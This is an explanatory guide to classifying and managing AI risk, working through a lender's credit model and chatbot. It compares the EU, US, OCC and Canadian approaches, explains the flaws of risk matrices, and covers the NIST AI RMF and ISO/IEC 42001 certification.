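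The factors and tiers are not binding. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the document, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrongful refusal by the model would count under the compliance or credit risks that the bank already manages. Banks will surely still read the framework, since it describes what an examiner may ask. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group also published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

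Factors suit unusual systems better than a list does, but two sensible people can weigh the same factors and reach different answers. Counting human oversight as a factor can also be self-defeating. If the lender gives the credit model a lower classification because loan officers check its work, it may then justify less checking, which would remove the reason for the lower classification. Vought's approach avoids this problem by letting a use count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

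### Points in Canada

Canada's federal government replaces much of this judgement with a scored questionnaire. Before a department starts using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has roughly a hundred questions and is filled in online. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data. Each answer earns points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum places the system at one of four levels. The level determines what the department must do, including who may make the final decision.

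| Level | Score | Expected effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must decide |

Other questions cover mitigation measures such as consultation, data quality checks and privacy protection. The tool deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

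The credit model would probably reach level II or III. It would score points for using personal data, for relying on a method the supplier keeps secret and for affecting people's finances, but fewer for irreversibility because a refused applicant can try another lender. Suppose its raw score is 58%, which is level III. Good answers on mitigation would bring the score below 50%, which is level II. A department could then let the model refuse applicants without a person making the final decision. Consultation and clean data are valuable, but they are a poor reason to remove a person who might catch the model's mistakes.

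The chatbot does not support any administrative decision, so the Canadian rules would not apply to it. If a department scored it anyway, it would most likely be rated level I.

Assigning points to answers makes it easier to compare hundreds of systems and to see which answer produced a result. It also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system that could ruin a few people's lives might be rated moderate risk because it is small, well documented and easy to explain.

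### Where the verdicts differ

The Canadian and US agency rules cover only public bodies, and the OCC framework is for examiners of national banks. The table therefore shows how each method would treat the two systems if that method applied to the lender.

| Method | Credit model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lists | High-risk by name | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is a machine |
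| M-25-21, consequence test | Presumed high-impact | Probably not high-impact |
| OCC, factors | Serious consequences, limited agency; mainly under the separate model-risk guidance | Modest now, but rises with each new permission |
| Canada, points | Probably level II or III | Outside the rules, or level I |

The credit model needs attention under all the methods. Canada's might allow it to make decisions on its own, but under the others that would be a reason for more care. The methods differ more on the chatbot, which makes no decisions but talks to thousands of customers. Only the OCC's factors give the lender much help with it.

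A lender writing its own baseline could combine these methods by checking every entry in its inventory against the EU and US lists, applying the consequence test to the rest, and using the OCC's factors to separate medium risk from low. When two methods give different results, the higher one should stand until someone records a good reason for the lower one. Points scoring is worth the effort mainly for organisations with so many systems that separate teams would otherwise classify them inconsistently.

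### Making a medium tier

Few laws have a medium tier. US agencies must apply all of the minimum practices to high-impact uses of AI, but need not apply any of them to other uses. The EU AI Act has a category between high-risk and unregulated, but it requires little of a chatbot beyond disclosure. Canada is the exception, with four levels. An organisation that wants to apply stricter controls to its chatbot than to its spam filter usually has to design the middle tier itself.

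The lender could require fewer controls for medium-risk systems. It might keep a named owner, tests before release and monitoring, and drop independent review and public consultation. This would save work and make it easy for staff to see what they have to do, but the lender might drop a control that a particular system needs.

The alternative is to keep every control but ask for less evidence that it works. For the credit model, the lender might test several years of past loans, write a 30-page impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone with no stake in the project. For the chatbot, two employees could check its answers to 200 real customer questions, write two pages on what might go wrong and show them to a colleague in another team. This approach makes it harder to overlook a whole kind of risk. It also makes it easier to move a system to the high tier, since the lender only has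 to deepen work it has already begun. But small teams may start to treat the two pages as a form to fill in.

Requiring less evidence seems the better default for medium-risk systems, except where a control would have nothing to act on. The chatbot makes no decisions, so customers have nothing to appeal. But a customer who relied on its wrong answer about the early repayment charge still needs somewhere to complain, and a complaints line costs the lender much less than an appeals process.

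### Severity times likelihood

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Staff commonly score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores, giving a result between 1 and 25. The grid is quick to use and fits on one slide, which probably explains much of its popularity.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood into five equal bands, scored 1 for up to 20%, 2 for 20% to 40%, and so on, and divide losses on a scale from 0 to 100 in the same way. Expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the loss, which gives the average loss if the situation arose many times.

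| | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 19% (band 1) | 79 (band 4) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 15.0 |
| Hazard B | 21% (band 2) | 41 (band 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 8.6 |

Hazard B gets the higher score although its expected loss is little more than half that of hazard A. An organisation that relied on the scores and had money to fix only one hazard would wrongly choose B. The error arises because the scores don't reflect where a hazard falls within its bands, and hazard A is near the top of both its bands while hazard B is near the bottom of both of its own.

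Very different risks can also share a score. A 1% chance of losing 61 falls in the same cell as hazard A, but its expected loss is 0.61, about 1/25 of hazard A's. Cox showed that matrices do worst when more severe outcomes are less likely. In such cases, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This inverse relationship is common in AI systems, which tend to make many small mistakes and an occasional terrible one.

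Finer bands would reduce these errors but not remove them, and they would not settle the more basic question of what the likelihood refers to. If the credit model wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, the likelihood for each applicant is 1%, which scores 1. The likelihood that it wrongly refuses at least one of the year's 40,000 applicants is practically 100%, which scores 5. With a severity of 3, the same model scores 3 or 15, and a project manager who wants the lower score can use the likelihood per applicant.

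A matrix can still help start a discussion, because it makes people say what they are worried about. To make the decision, the lender should use numbers where it has them. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $500 on average, 400 wrongful refusals a year cost applicants $200,000, which the lender can compare with the price of better testing. The average can hide the few applicants who lose a car and then a job, so the lender should look at the worst cases separately. Where the lender has no usable estimate of likelihood, as with most new systems, classifying by consequence alone is safer. The EU's lists and the American test for high-impact AI do roughly that, since neither requires multiplying by a probability.

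### How classification goes wrong

All these methods leave the first judgement to the organisation that builds or uses the system, and that organisation usually has a reason to prefer a lower risk classification. The project manager who classifies a system may also have to pay for the tests that a high classification requires, and may have promised a launch date. Even an honest manager might then classify a doubtful case as medium risk.

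In September 2026 the inspector general, or internal watchdog, of the US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small firms with loans, published a review of the agency's progress on the federal AI requirements. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency had posted its first inventory in March, two months late, and had left out a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans.

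The inspector general believed that the pilot met the definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They may have had an argument, since a flag only starts an inquiry and a person presumably decides what to do next. Fraud detection is among the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact under Vought's memorandum, but the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an official who denies that the model has that role can claim that the presumption never applied. Still, the inspector general has the better case, because a business owner whose loan is flagged may face an investigation that she would otherwise have avoided, and under the memorandum even AI that merely informs a decision counts as a source of risk. A written determination would at least have revealed the disagreement before an auditor found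 it.

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include a process for collecting every AI use across the agency and a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The omission from the inventory may have been the more serious failure, because a Chief AI Officer can overrule a bad classification only if she knows about the system.

Relabeling a system can have the same effect as misjudging its risk. A decision may be called a "recommendation", a score an "insight", and a system in daily use a "pilot". The "pilot" label is especially tempting for federal agencies because of the exemption for pilots. A reviewer can get past most labels by asking whether a different output would change what happens to a particular applicant, such as whether she gets a loan. If it would, the name of the output does not matter. Some agencies also reclassified uses under pressure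 from an approaching compliance deadline.

An honest classification can also go out of date as a use grows, and a trial can grow quickly. Alongside the inspector general's finding, Bracken mentions a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with the data company Palantir in January for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". In July the agency said it was expanding its work with Palantir against fraud in pandemic relief programs. This may or may not be the pilot that the inspector general had in mind.

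Under Vought's memorandum, an agency must reassess a system after a "significant modification", defined as a change to the system, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This includes a new context or purpose, even when the software stays the same. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework likewise suggests that a bank may reassess a use whenever that use changes materially.

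The lender's chatbot could become high-risk through changes that each look like a small improvement. At first it only explains loan terms. The customer service team then lets it ask about income so that its answers are more relevant. Later, to save applicants time, it starts telling them whether they are likely to qualify. It is now assessing creditworthiness, which the EU AI Act names as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. The lender would then be responsible for the technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment of a system that it had classified as medium-risk and did not build.

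If someone had been required to read the "not for" row in the inventory before approving a change, they would have caught this at the second or third step. The lender should therefore reopen the classification whenever a system gets a new purpose, new data, a new group of users or a new power to act, and once a year in any case. Someone outside the project should confirm the result, and moving a system down a tier should require more evidence than moving it up.

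## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

Once the lender has classified its credit model as high-risk, it needs a method for managing the risk, which the AI RMF supplies mostly in its Core. NIST divides the Core's four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result rather than a task. Govern 1.6, for example, is met when an organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and has given that work enough resources. The organisation chooses how to achieve each result, although NIST's online Playbook suggests actions.

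| Function | Subjects of its categories | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies; accountability and training; workforce diversity and human roles; risk culture; outside feedback; suppliers | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Context; type of system; benefits and costs; components; impacts on people | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Choice of metrics; evaluation; tracking over time; checks on the measurements | 4 | 22 |
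| Manage | Priorities and responses; benefits and shutdown; suppliers; monitoring and communication | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage. Users can choose which of the 72 subcategories to adopt, so a small lender could adopt 20 and truthfully say that it uses the framework.

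### The four functions applied to the credit model

Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of AI systems. For the credit model, half a page of board minutes could record which executive accepts the risk. Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers. If the model went down and a loan officer needed half an hour per application without it, a day's 160 applications would take 80 hours, or ten officers working all day. A lender with two officers needs a written plan for which applications will wait, who else can help and what to tell applicants.

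Map is about understanding a system and its setting before measuring anything. Under Map 2.2, the organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. Suppose the software company built the model from records of borrowers with at least three years of credit history. The lender would then note that recommendations for recent immigrants and 19-year-olds are unreliable, and that loan officers should decide those cases themselves.

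Map 5.1 asks for the likelihood and size of each impact, based on evidence such as similar past uses, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. These estimates go into a register of impacts. One line might estimate 400 wrongful refusals a year at an average cost of $500 to the applicant, with a source for each figure. Another would cover the rare applicant who loses a car and then a job. NIST expects the organisation to then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead, and the lender may well decide that it doesn't need a model.

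Measure is the largest function, and 13 of its 22 subcategories concern evaluating the system itself. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias. The lender could tabulate refusal and error rates by applicant group, as far as the law lets it hold the data. It should include the loan officers' past record for comparison. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes that systems meant to assist or replace people need a human baseline of this kind, and that it is hard to construct because people and machines do the work differently.

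Measure 1.1 may be more useful than it looks. The organisation starts with metrics for its most significant risks and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. For example, the lender cannot directly measure wrongful refusals, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It would record this gap in a short note and propose a substitute, such as approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would have refused and seeing how many repay. The lender may be reluctant to do this because it would lose money on some of the loans.

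In the Manage function, the organization uses the results to make decisions. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. It records the decision on a signed page, with the test results behind it and any conditions. Manage 1.3 covers the response to each high-priority risk, which can be to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The lender could mitigate the risk of wrongful refusals by having a second officer review applications that fall just below the cut-off. It could avoid part of the risk by not using the model for people with short credit histories. It could also transfer its own losses to the software company by contract, but that would not help refused applicants.

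Manage 1.4 has a related gap. It calls for documentation of the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are in place) to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. NIST defines end users as the people who use a system for a purpose, which here means the loan officers. The applicant is an "affected individual" in NIST's terms, so a lender could follow Manage 1.4 exactly without documenting the risk to her. The lender should include a separate entry for that risk.

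### Seven characteristics and the trade-offs between them

The evaluations under Measure refer to seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For the credit model, they mean roughly the following:

- **Valid and reliable:** it predicts repayment accurately for this lender's applicants and continues to do so.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails without causing further damage.
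- **Accountable and transparent:** people can find out what happened to an application and who is responsible.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** staff can tell how the model produced a score and why an applicant received it.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it limits what others can learn about applicants from their data.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** it does not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

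NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Explaining a lending model's scores is of little use if the model cannot predict repayment. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics, because outsiders can hardly judge whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

NIST also warns that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. A model could be equally accurate for every group while the lender's online application form remained unusable for blind customers. Bias can also occur without any prejudice. It can come from an institution's habits, unrepresentative data or the way people read a system's output, as when a loan officer assumes that the score must be right.

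The characteristics can conflict. NIST gives the example that interpretability can conflict with predictive accuracy or with privacy. Privacy techniques can also make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which may affect fairness. If only 300 applicants a year come from one immigrant community, random noise added to protect their privacy could hide that the model misjudges them.

For the lender, the hardest choice is probably between accuracy and interpretability. Suppose a simple points-based model would wrongly refuse 480 people a year instead of 400, but a loan officer could explain every point, so every refused applicant could see the reason and correct a mistake in her file. According to NIST, analysis can identify and measure such a trade-off, but not determine how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should be open about its choice and able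 to justify it. The law may settle part of the question, since US lenders have to give refused applicants the main reasons.

### Profiles

A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting, such as hiring. An organisation can also write a current profile, which describes how it manages AI risk now, and a target profile, which describes what it wants to achieve. The differences between the two become its work list. Part of the lender's might look like this:

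| Subcategory | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.2, supplier failures | No plan | A plan that staff have tried out for a day without the model |
| Measure 1.3, assessment by people who did not build the system | The software company's own tests | A yearly check by staff outside consumer lending |
| Measure 3.3, problem reports and appeals | Each branch keeps its own complaints | A monthly count of disputed and reversed refusals |

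The method costs little and helps a manager argue for a budget. But NIST prescribes no template, so two lenders' profiles may be hard to compare. Each organisation also sets its own target, and an unambitious target produces a short work list.

NIST also writes its own profiles. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies across sectors and lists 12 risks and over 200 suggested actions, according to the overview *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. NIST prepared it under an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still presents the profile as a resource.

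For the lender's chatbot, the most important of the 12 risks is confabulation, which means producing false or misleading output, usually in a confident tone. A wrong answer about the early repayment charge is a typical case. *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, the audit firm BABL AI's summary of the April 2024 draft, also lists data privacy, information security and "human-AI configuration", or how people and the system work together. These matter too, because a customer may type in her account number, someone may trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions, and many customers will trust a fluent answer more than they should. Violent recommendations and intellectual property, also on the list, are much less of a worry for a chatbot that explains loan terms.

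The lender should therefore start from these four risks and pick the actions that address them. At two hours each, all 200 actions would take one employee ten weeks, which is too much work for a medium-risk system. For confabulation, the lender could produce the results of a test on real customer questions, a list of the wrong answers and a record of what it changed.

A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of 7 April, proposes guidance that would point operators to specific risk practices and help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, autonomous vehicles, and systems that monitor industrial plants. Operators may need such systems to give the same output every time for the same input,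 which ordinary chatbots do not reliably do. They may also need them to lose performance gradually rather than all at once, and to fail safely.

NIST's *Concept Note*, the project page, invites people to join a mailing list and a "community of interest" to give feedback. The profile was still only a concept note when NIST last updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, and NIST has published no draft. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the lender may eventually have a reason to read the profile, though the examples are mostly about machinery and networks.

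### No thresholds and one firm line

The AI RMF does not set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that an organisation accepts or a law allows. Under Map 1.5, each organisation determines and documents its own. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgement. Many subcategories call for documentation, but none specifies how much evidence is enough. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, so a company that wants a certificate usually turns to ISO/IEC 42001.

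NIST is firmer about AI systems that present unacceptable negative risk, saying that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples are cases where serious harm is about to happen or is already happening, or where there is a risk of catastrophe. These examples limit the organisation's freedom to decide what is unacceptable, because whether a system is already doing severe harm is largely a question of fact. If the lender found that the model was refusing nearly everyone from one town because of a data error, it could hardly claim to follow the framework while leaving the model on. But the framework is voluntary, so NIST would not force the lender to turn the model off.

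In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) strongly agree with this principle but want a regulator to apply it. They credit NIST with giving people a common language for risk, but argue that its framework "should not be a substitute for binding regulations" because companies are free to ignore it and it specifies no acceptable level of risk. Their proposal would require developers of the most advanced AI to show that certain risks stay below limits set by regulators. The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

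A stronger form of the objection is that a company can justify almost any decision with a method that has no outside limits. Suppose the evidence suggests that the credit model wrongly refuses three applicants in a hundred. The lender then sets its tolerance at four, so the residual risk is within tolerance, as Measure 2.6 requires, and an executive signs the approval. A competitor with a tolerance of one in a hundred would reject the same model, and both companies would have followed the framework.

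The records provide some restraint, because an executive has to sign off on the figure of four in a hundred, and a regulator or a court might later ask her why she chose it. Writing down the tolerance before anyone sees the test results would help more, since it would at least prevent the lender from fitting the limit to the model. The AI RMF does not require that order, so a baseline framework should require it.

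NIST leaves risk tolerance open because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and its context, and changes as systems, policies and norms change. It says organisations should follow the limits set by laws, regulators or professional bodies, and define a reasonable tolerance only where there are none. Experts also do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and a metric can be too simple, miss differences between groups or be open to gaming. NIST concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle on a tolerance.

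These are good reasons not to put a single number in a document that covers both spam filters and cancer diagnosis, but they are much weaker reasons for having no number for consumer loans. A financial regulator could set that number, and so could the lender in its own baseline.

Thresholds may suit the credit model better than the systems Wasil and colleagues have in mind. One of their illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 risk that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major threat to global security. Nobody can check such a figure by counting past cases, but a lender that makes 40,000 decisions a year can estimate its error rate reasonably well if it will pay for the random sample.

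### The unfinished revision

More than a year after the AI Action Plan ordered NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, the agency has not published a revised text, so version 1.0 remains current. A notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the web edition of the framework's opening pages, describes the new version as "in progress". The responsible NIST programme's page, updated on 30 September 2026, announces a draft method for evaluating AI systems but no new edition of the AI RMF.

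The order may change the Core less than its wording suggests, because none of the Core's 72 subcategories contains the word "misinformation" or the phrase "climate change". Measure 2.12 comes closest to climate, covering the environmental impact and sustainability of AI models. Misinformation is more relevant to the Generative AI Profile, a separate document that the order does not name.

In the Core, Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Deleting Govern 3 outright would also remove Govern 3.2, which defines people's roles in overseeing AI systems, so an editor would presumably move Govern 3.2 elsewhere.

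The future of Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, is less clear. A narrow reading of the order would leave it unchanged, since testing whether a model misjudges some applicants is separate from who is on the team that runs the test. A broad reading might weaken it. The lender should keep its bias tests in either case, because laws against discrimination in lending do not depend on NIST's wording.

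NIST gives major revisions a new whole number (2.0, 3.0) and minor ones a new decimal (1.1, 1.2). Separately from the Action Plan's order, it expects to hold a formal review with input from the AI community by 2028. A lender that builds its baseline on the framework should cite version 1.0 by number and keep a copy, so that a change to NIST's website does not alter the lender's rules before the lender has read the change.

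## What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for and how certification works

ISO/IEC 42001 is less flexible than the AI RMF because an organisation must meet every requirement in Clauses 4 to 10 to conform. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which is identical to the international text, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance.

### The cycle from Clause 4 to Clause 10

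The clauses follow the plan-do-check-act cycle of ISO's other management-system standards. For the lender, they might mean the following:

| Clause | Stage | What the organisation must do | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Plan | Determine its roles, the interested parties and the scope of the management system | Decides that both AI systems are in scope |
| 5 Leadership | Plan | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The chief executive signs a two-page policy and names someone to report on it |
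| 6 Planning | Plan | Set risk criteria and objectives, and plan how to assess and treat risks | Sets a limit on wrongful refusals |
| 7 Support | Plan | Provide money, competent staff and controlled documents | Trains loan officers and keeps proof of it |
| 8 Operation | Do | Carry out the plans, repeat the assessments and control suppliers | Assesses both systems and checks the software company's work |
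| 9 Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor, run internal audits and hold management reviews | Reviews refusals monthly and audits the process yearly |
| 10 Improvement | Act | Correct failures and their causes | Changes a form that staff keep filling in wrongly |

Clause 4 requires the organisation to formally determine its role with respect to the AI systems in scope. According to *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026), an article from the audit firm Schellman, other ISO frameworks have no equivalent requirement. The lender is an AI customer for the credit model, and may also be an AI producer, because the standard counts deployers as producers. It may also be a provider of the chatbot, since it offers the chatbot to its own customers. These roles help determine which controls apply.

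Suppose an internal audit under Clause 9 samples 60 cases in which a loan officer overrode the model and finds no written reason in 12 of them. The lender first fills in the missing reasons as far as it can. Many organisations would stop there. The lender then looks for the cause, finds that the form lets officers skip the field, and checks whether other forms have the same fault. It changes the form and later checks that the change worked. Clause 10.2 requires all of these steps, with records.

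### Assessing and treating risk

Before assessing risks, the organisation must set risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.1 contains no figures, so the lender has to choose its own limits, such as no more than one wrongful refusal in a hundred applications.

Clause 6.1.2 covers the risk assessment. The lender identifies risks, works out their possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and estimates a realistic likelihood where it can. From these it determines the level of each risk, compares the level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The process must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, so the lender has to write down details such as whether staff score likelihood per applicant or per year.

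The clause shares a weakness with ISO 31000, because it covers risks that help or hinder the organisation's own AI objectives. The lender should therefore also adopt an objective about applicants, such as fairness, which the standard lists as a possible objective.

Risk treatment, under Clause 6.1.3, starts from the results. Suppose the assessment finds that the model often wrongly refuses people with short credit histories. The lender would then:

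1. choose a treatment, such as having loan officers decide those applications without the model
2. determine the controls that this needs, such as a rule that diverts the applications and training for the officers
3. compare its controls with the list in Annex A, to check that it has not left out a necessary one
4. add controls of its own where the annex has nothing suitable
5. write a Statement of Applicability and a treatment plan
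6. get approval from the designated managers for the plan and for the residual risk

The annex comes third because a team that starts with its list will produce controls for risks it doesn't have and may overlook its actual risks. The approval is weaker than its American counterpart in Vought's memorandum, which requires an independent reviewer's comments first. Clause 6.1.3 lets the organisation designate any manager to approve, including the one who wants to launch the product.

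Clause 8 requires the lender to keep acting on these plans. Under 8.2, it repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. Under 8.3, it carries out the treatment plan, verifies that the treatment works and revises the plan if it does not. If wrongful refusals stay high after officers take over the short-history cases, the lender has to try a different treatment.

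### Assessing the impact on people

The system impact assessment in Clause 6.1.4 covers only consequences for individuals, groups and societies. It must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, in the technical and social setting where the organisation uses it. For the credit model, a foreseeable misuse is staff using the score to set interest rates, which the lender's inventory rules out. The social setting matters because a wrongful refusal does more harm in a town with one lender than in a city with thirty.

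The guidance in Annex B suggests considering effects on people's legal position and life opportunities, finances, well-being and human rights, with attention to groups such as children and elderly people. One question it lists is whether an AI system could prevent access to loans. The lender must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, so it has to take account of harm to applicants even if its objectives don't mention them. However, the lender decides who else may see the results, and a refused applicant has no right to read them.

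Dhiman says an impact assessment is necessary when a system's potential impact is high. Clause 6.1.4 sets no such threshold, although Annex B lets the organisation define when an assessment is needed. It is safer to assume that the chatbot needs a short assessment.

Risk and impact assessments also have oddly different timing rules. Clause 8.4 requires a new impact assessment at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change, but it does not mention changes that happen without being proposed. If a local factory closed and many applicants lost their jobs, the lender would have to reassess its risks at once but could leave the impact assessment until its next planned date. This may just be loose drafting, and it is sensible to repeat both assessments in such a case.

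Companion standards supply some of the method that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. The notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 sets out the impact assessment in more detail. A lender can get a certificate without following either standard. EN 18286 is a separate European standard for compliance with the AI Act. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* dates it to summer 2026.

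### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine headings. Each heading has one objective, except the AI system life cycle heading, which has separate objectives for managing development and for the stages of a system's life. The table gives an example control from each heading.

| Heading | Controls | Example | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A.2.4: review the AI policy at planned intervals | The board reads it every January |
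| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | A.3.3: a process for reporting concerns | An officer can report that colleagues approve recommendations unread |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A.4.3: document the data resources | A note on the source and age of credit files |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | A.5.5: assess societal impacts | A check on whether one district loses most of its access to credit |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | A.6.2.8: keep event logs, at least during use | The time, input and output of each recommendation |
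| A.7 Data | 5 | A.7.5: record where data came from | A record of which agency supplied each credit file |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | A.8.4: a plan for telling users about incidents | Loan officers hear about a fault the same day |
| A.9 Use | 3 | A.9.4: use the system as intended | Nobody sets interest rates with the score |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | A.10.2: allocate responsibilities | The contract names who tests each new version |

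Most of the controls require the organisation to define, document or record things rather than reach a particular result. Under A.6.2.4, for example, the lender must define its tests and the criteria for using them. Annex B suggests that the criteria could include acceptable error rates but doesn't specify any. It also suggests using the performance of non-AI processes as context, much like NIST's human baseline.

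### The Statement of Applicability

The Statement of Applicability lists the controls that the organisation needs and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It can exclude a control generally or for a particular system. Four lines of the lender's statement might read:

| Control | Applied? | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Yes, both systems | A refusal or a wrong answer can cost people money | A full assessment for the credit model, two pages for the chatbot |
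| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Yes, both systems | Performance can fall as applicants, loan terms or the software change | Monthly refusal figures and samples of chatbot answers |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes, both systems | Customers notice some errors before staff do | A complaint form and a log of responses |
| A.6.2.3 Documentation of design and development | No, for the credit model | The software company designed the model, and the lender neither trains nor alters it | The contract, which obliges the company to supply its own documentation |

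The exclusion is reasonable because the software company still does the work and the contract lets the lender see it. It would no longer be reasonable if the lender began retraining the model on its own borrowers' data. Bad reasons are easy to spot when they have to be written down. For example, if the lender excluded A.8.3 because it receives few complaints, an auditor should ask whether customers have any way to complain.

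*ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), a guide from the software vendor SureCloud, says the statement is what auditors test and advises having evidence for each entry beyond the policy document. It also names impact assessment as the control area organisations most often overlook.

### From scope to certificate

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, a company that audits management systems. The general rules for such audits are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to quality and security certificates as well. The process usually goes as follows:

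1. **Scope.** The lender documents which activities and AI systems its management system covers. The certification body then works out how much audit time this scope needs and picks a team with the right knowledge.
2. **First-stage audit.** The auditors read the policy, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and other documents, and judge whether the lender is ready for the next stage.
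3. **Second-stage audit.** The auditors interview staff and inspect records to find out whether the lender does what its documents describe. They might pick 20 refused applications and ask to see the loan officer's reason for each.
4. **Nonconformities.** These are requirements that the lender has failed to meet. For a minor one, such as two missing training records, the lender needs an acceptable plan to correct it. A major one, such as having no impact assessment for the credit model, blocks the certificate until the auditors have verified the correction.
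5. **Decision.** Someone at the certification body who did not carry out the audit reviews the report and grants or refuses the certificate.
6. **Surveillance.** The certificate typically lasts three years. The auditors return every year for a smaller audit, and a recertification audit follows before the certificate expires.

The certification body can also make special visits and can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate. All these audits rely on samples. A sample of 20 applications out of 40,000 is enough to show whether officers generally record their reasons, but far too small to estimate how often the model is wrong.

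### Rules for the auditors

For its first year and a half, ISO/IEC 42001 had no companion standard for auditors. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general auditing rules. On its product page for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), BSI says specific competence criteria are needed because the certification market is new.

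Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems, which can be in another field such as information security. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and the kind of AI the client uses. One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging a lender's bias tests, so the expertise of the other team members matters a good deal. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can count three information-security audits in place of the three AI audits they would otherwise need.

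Other rules protect the auditors' independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. These rules remove the worst conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

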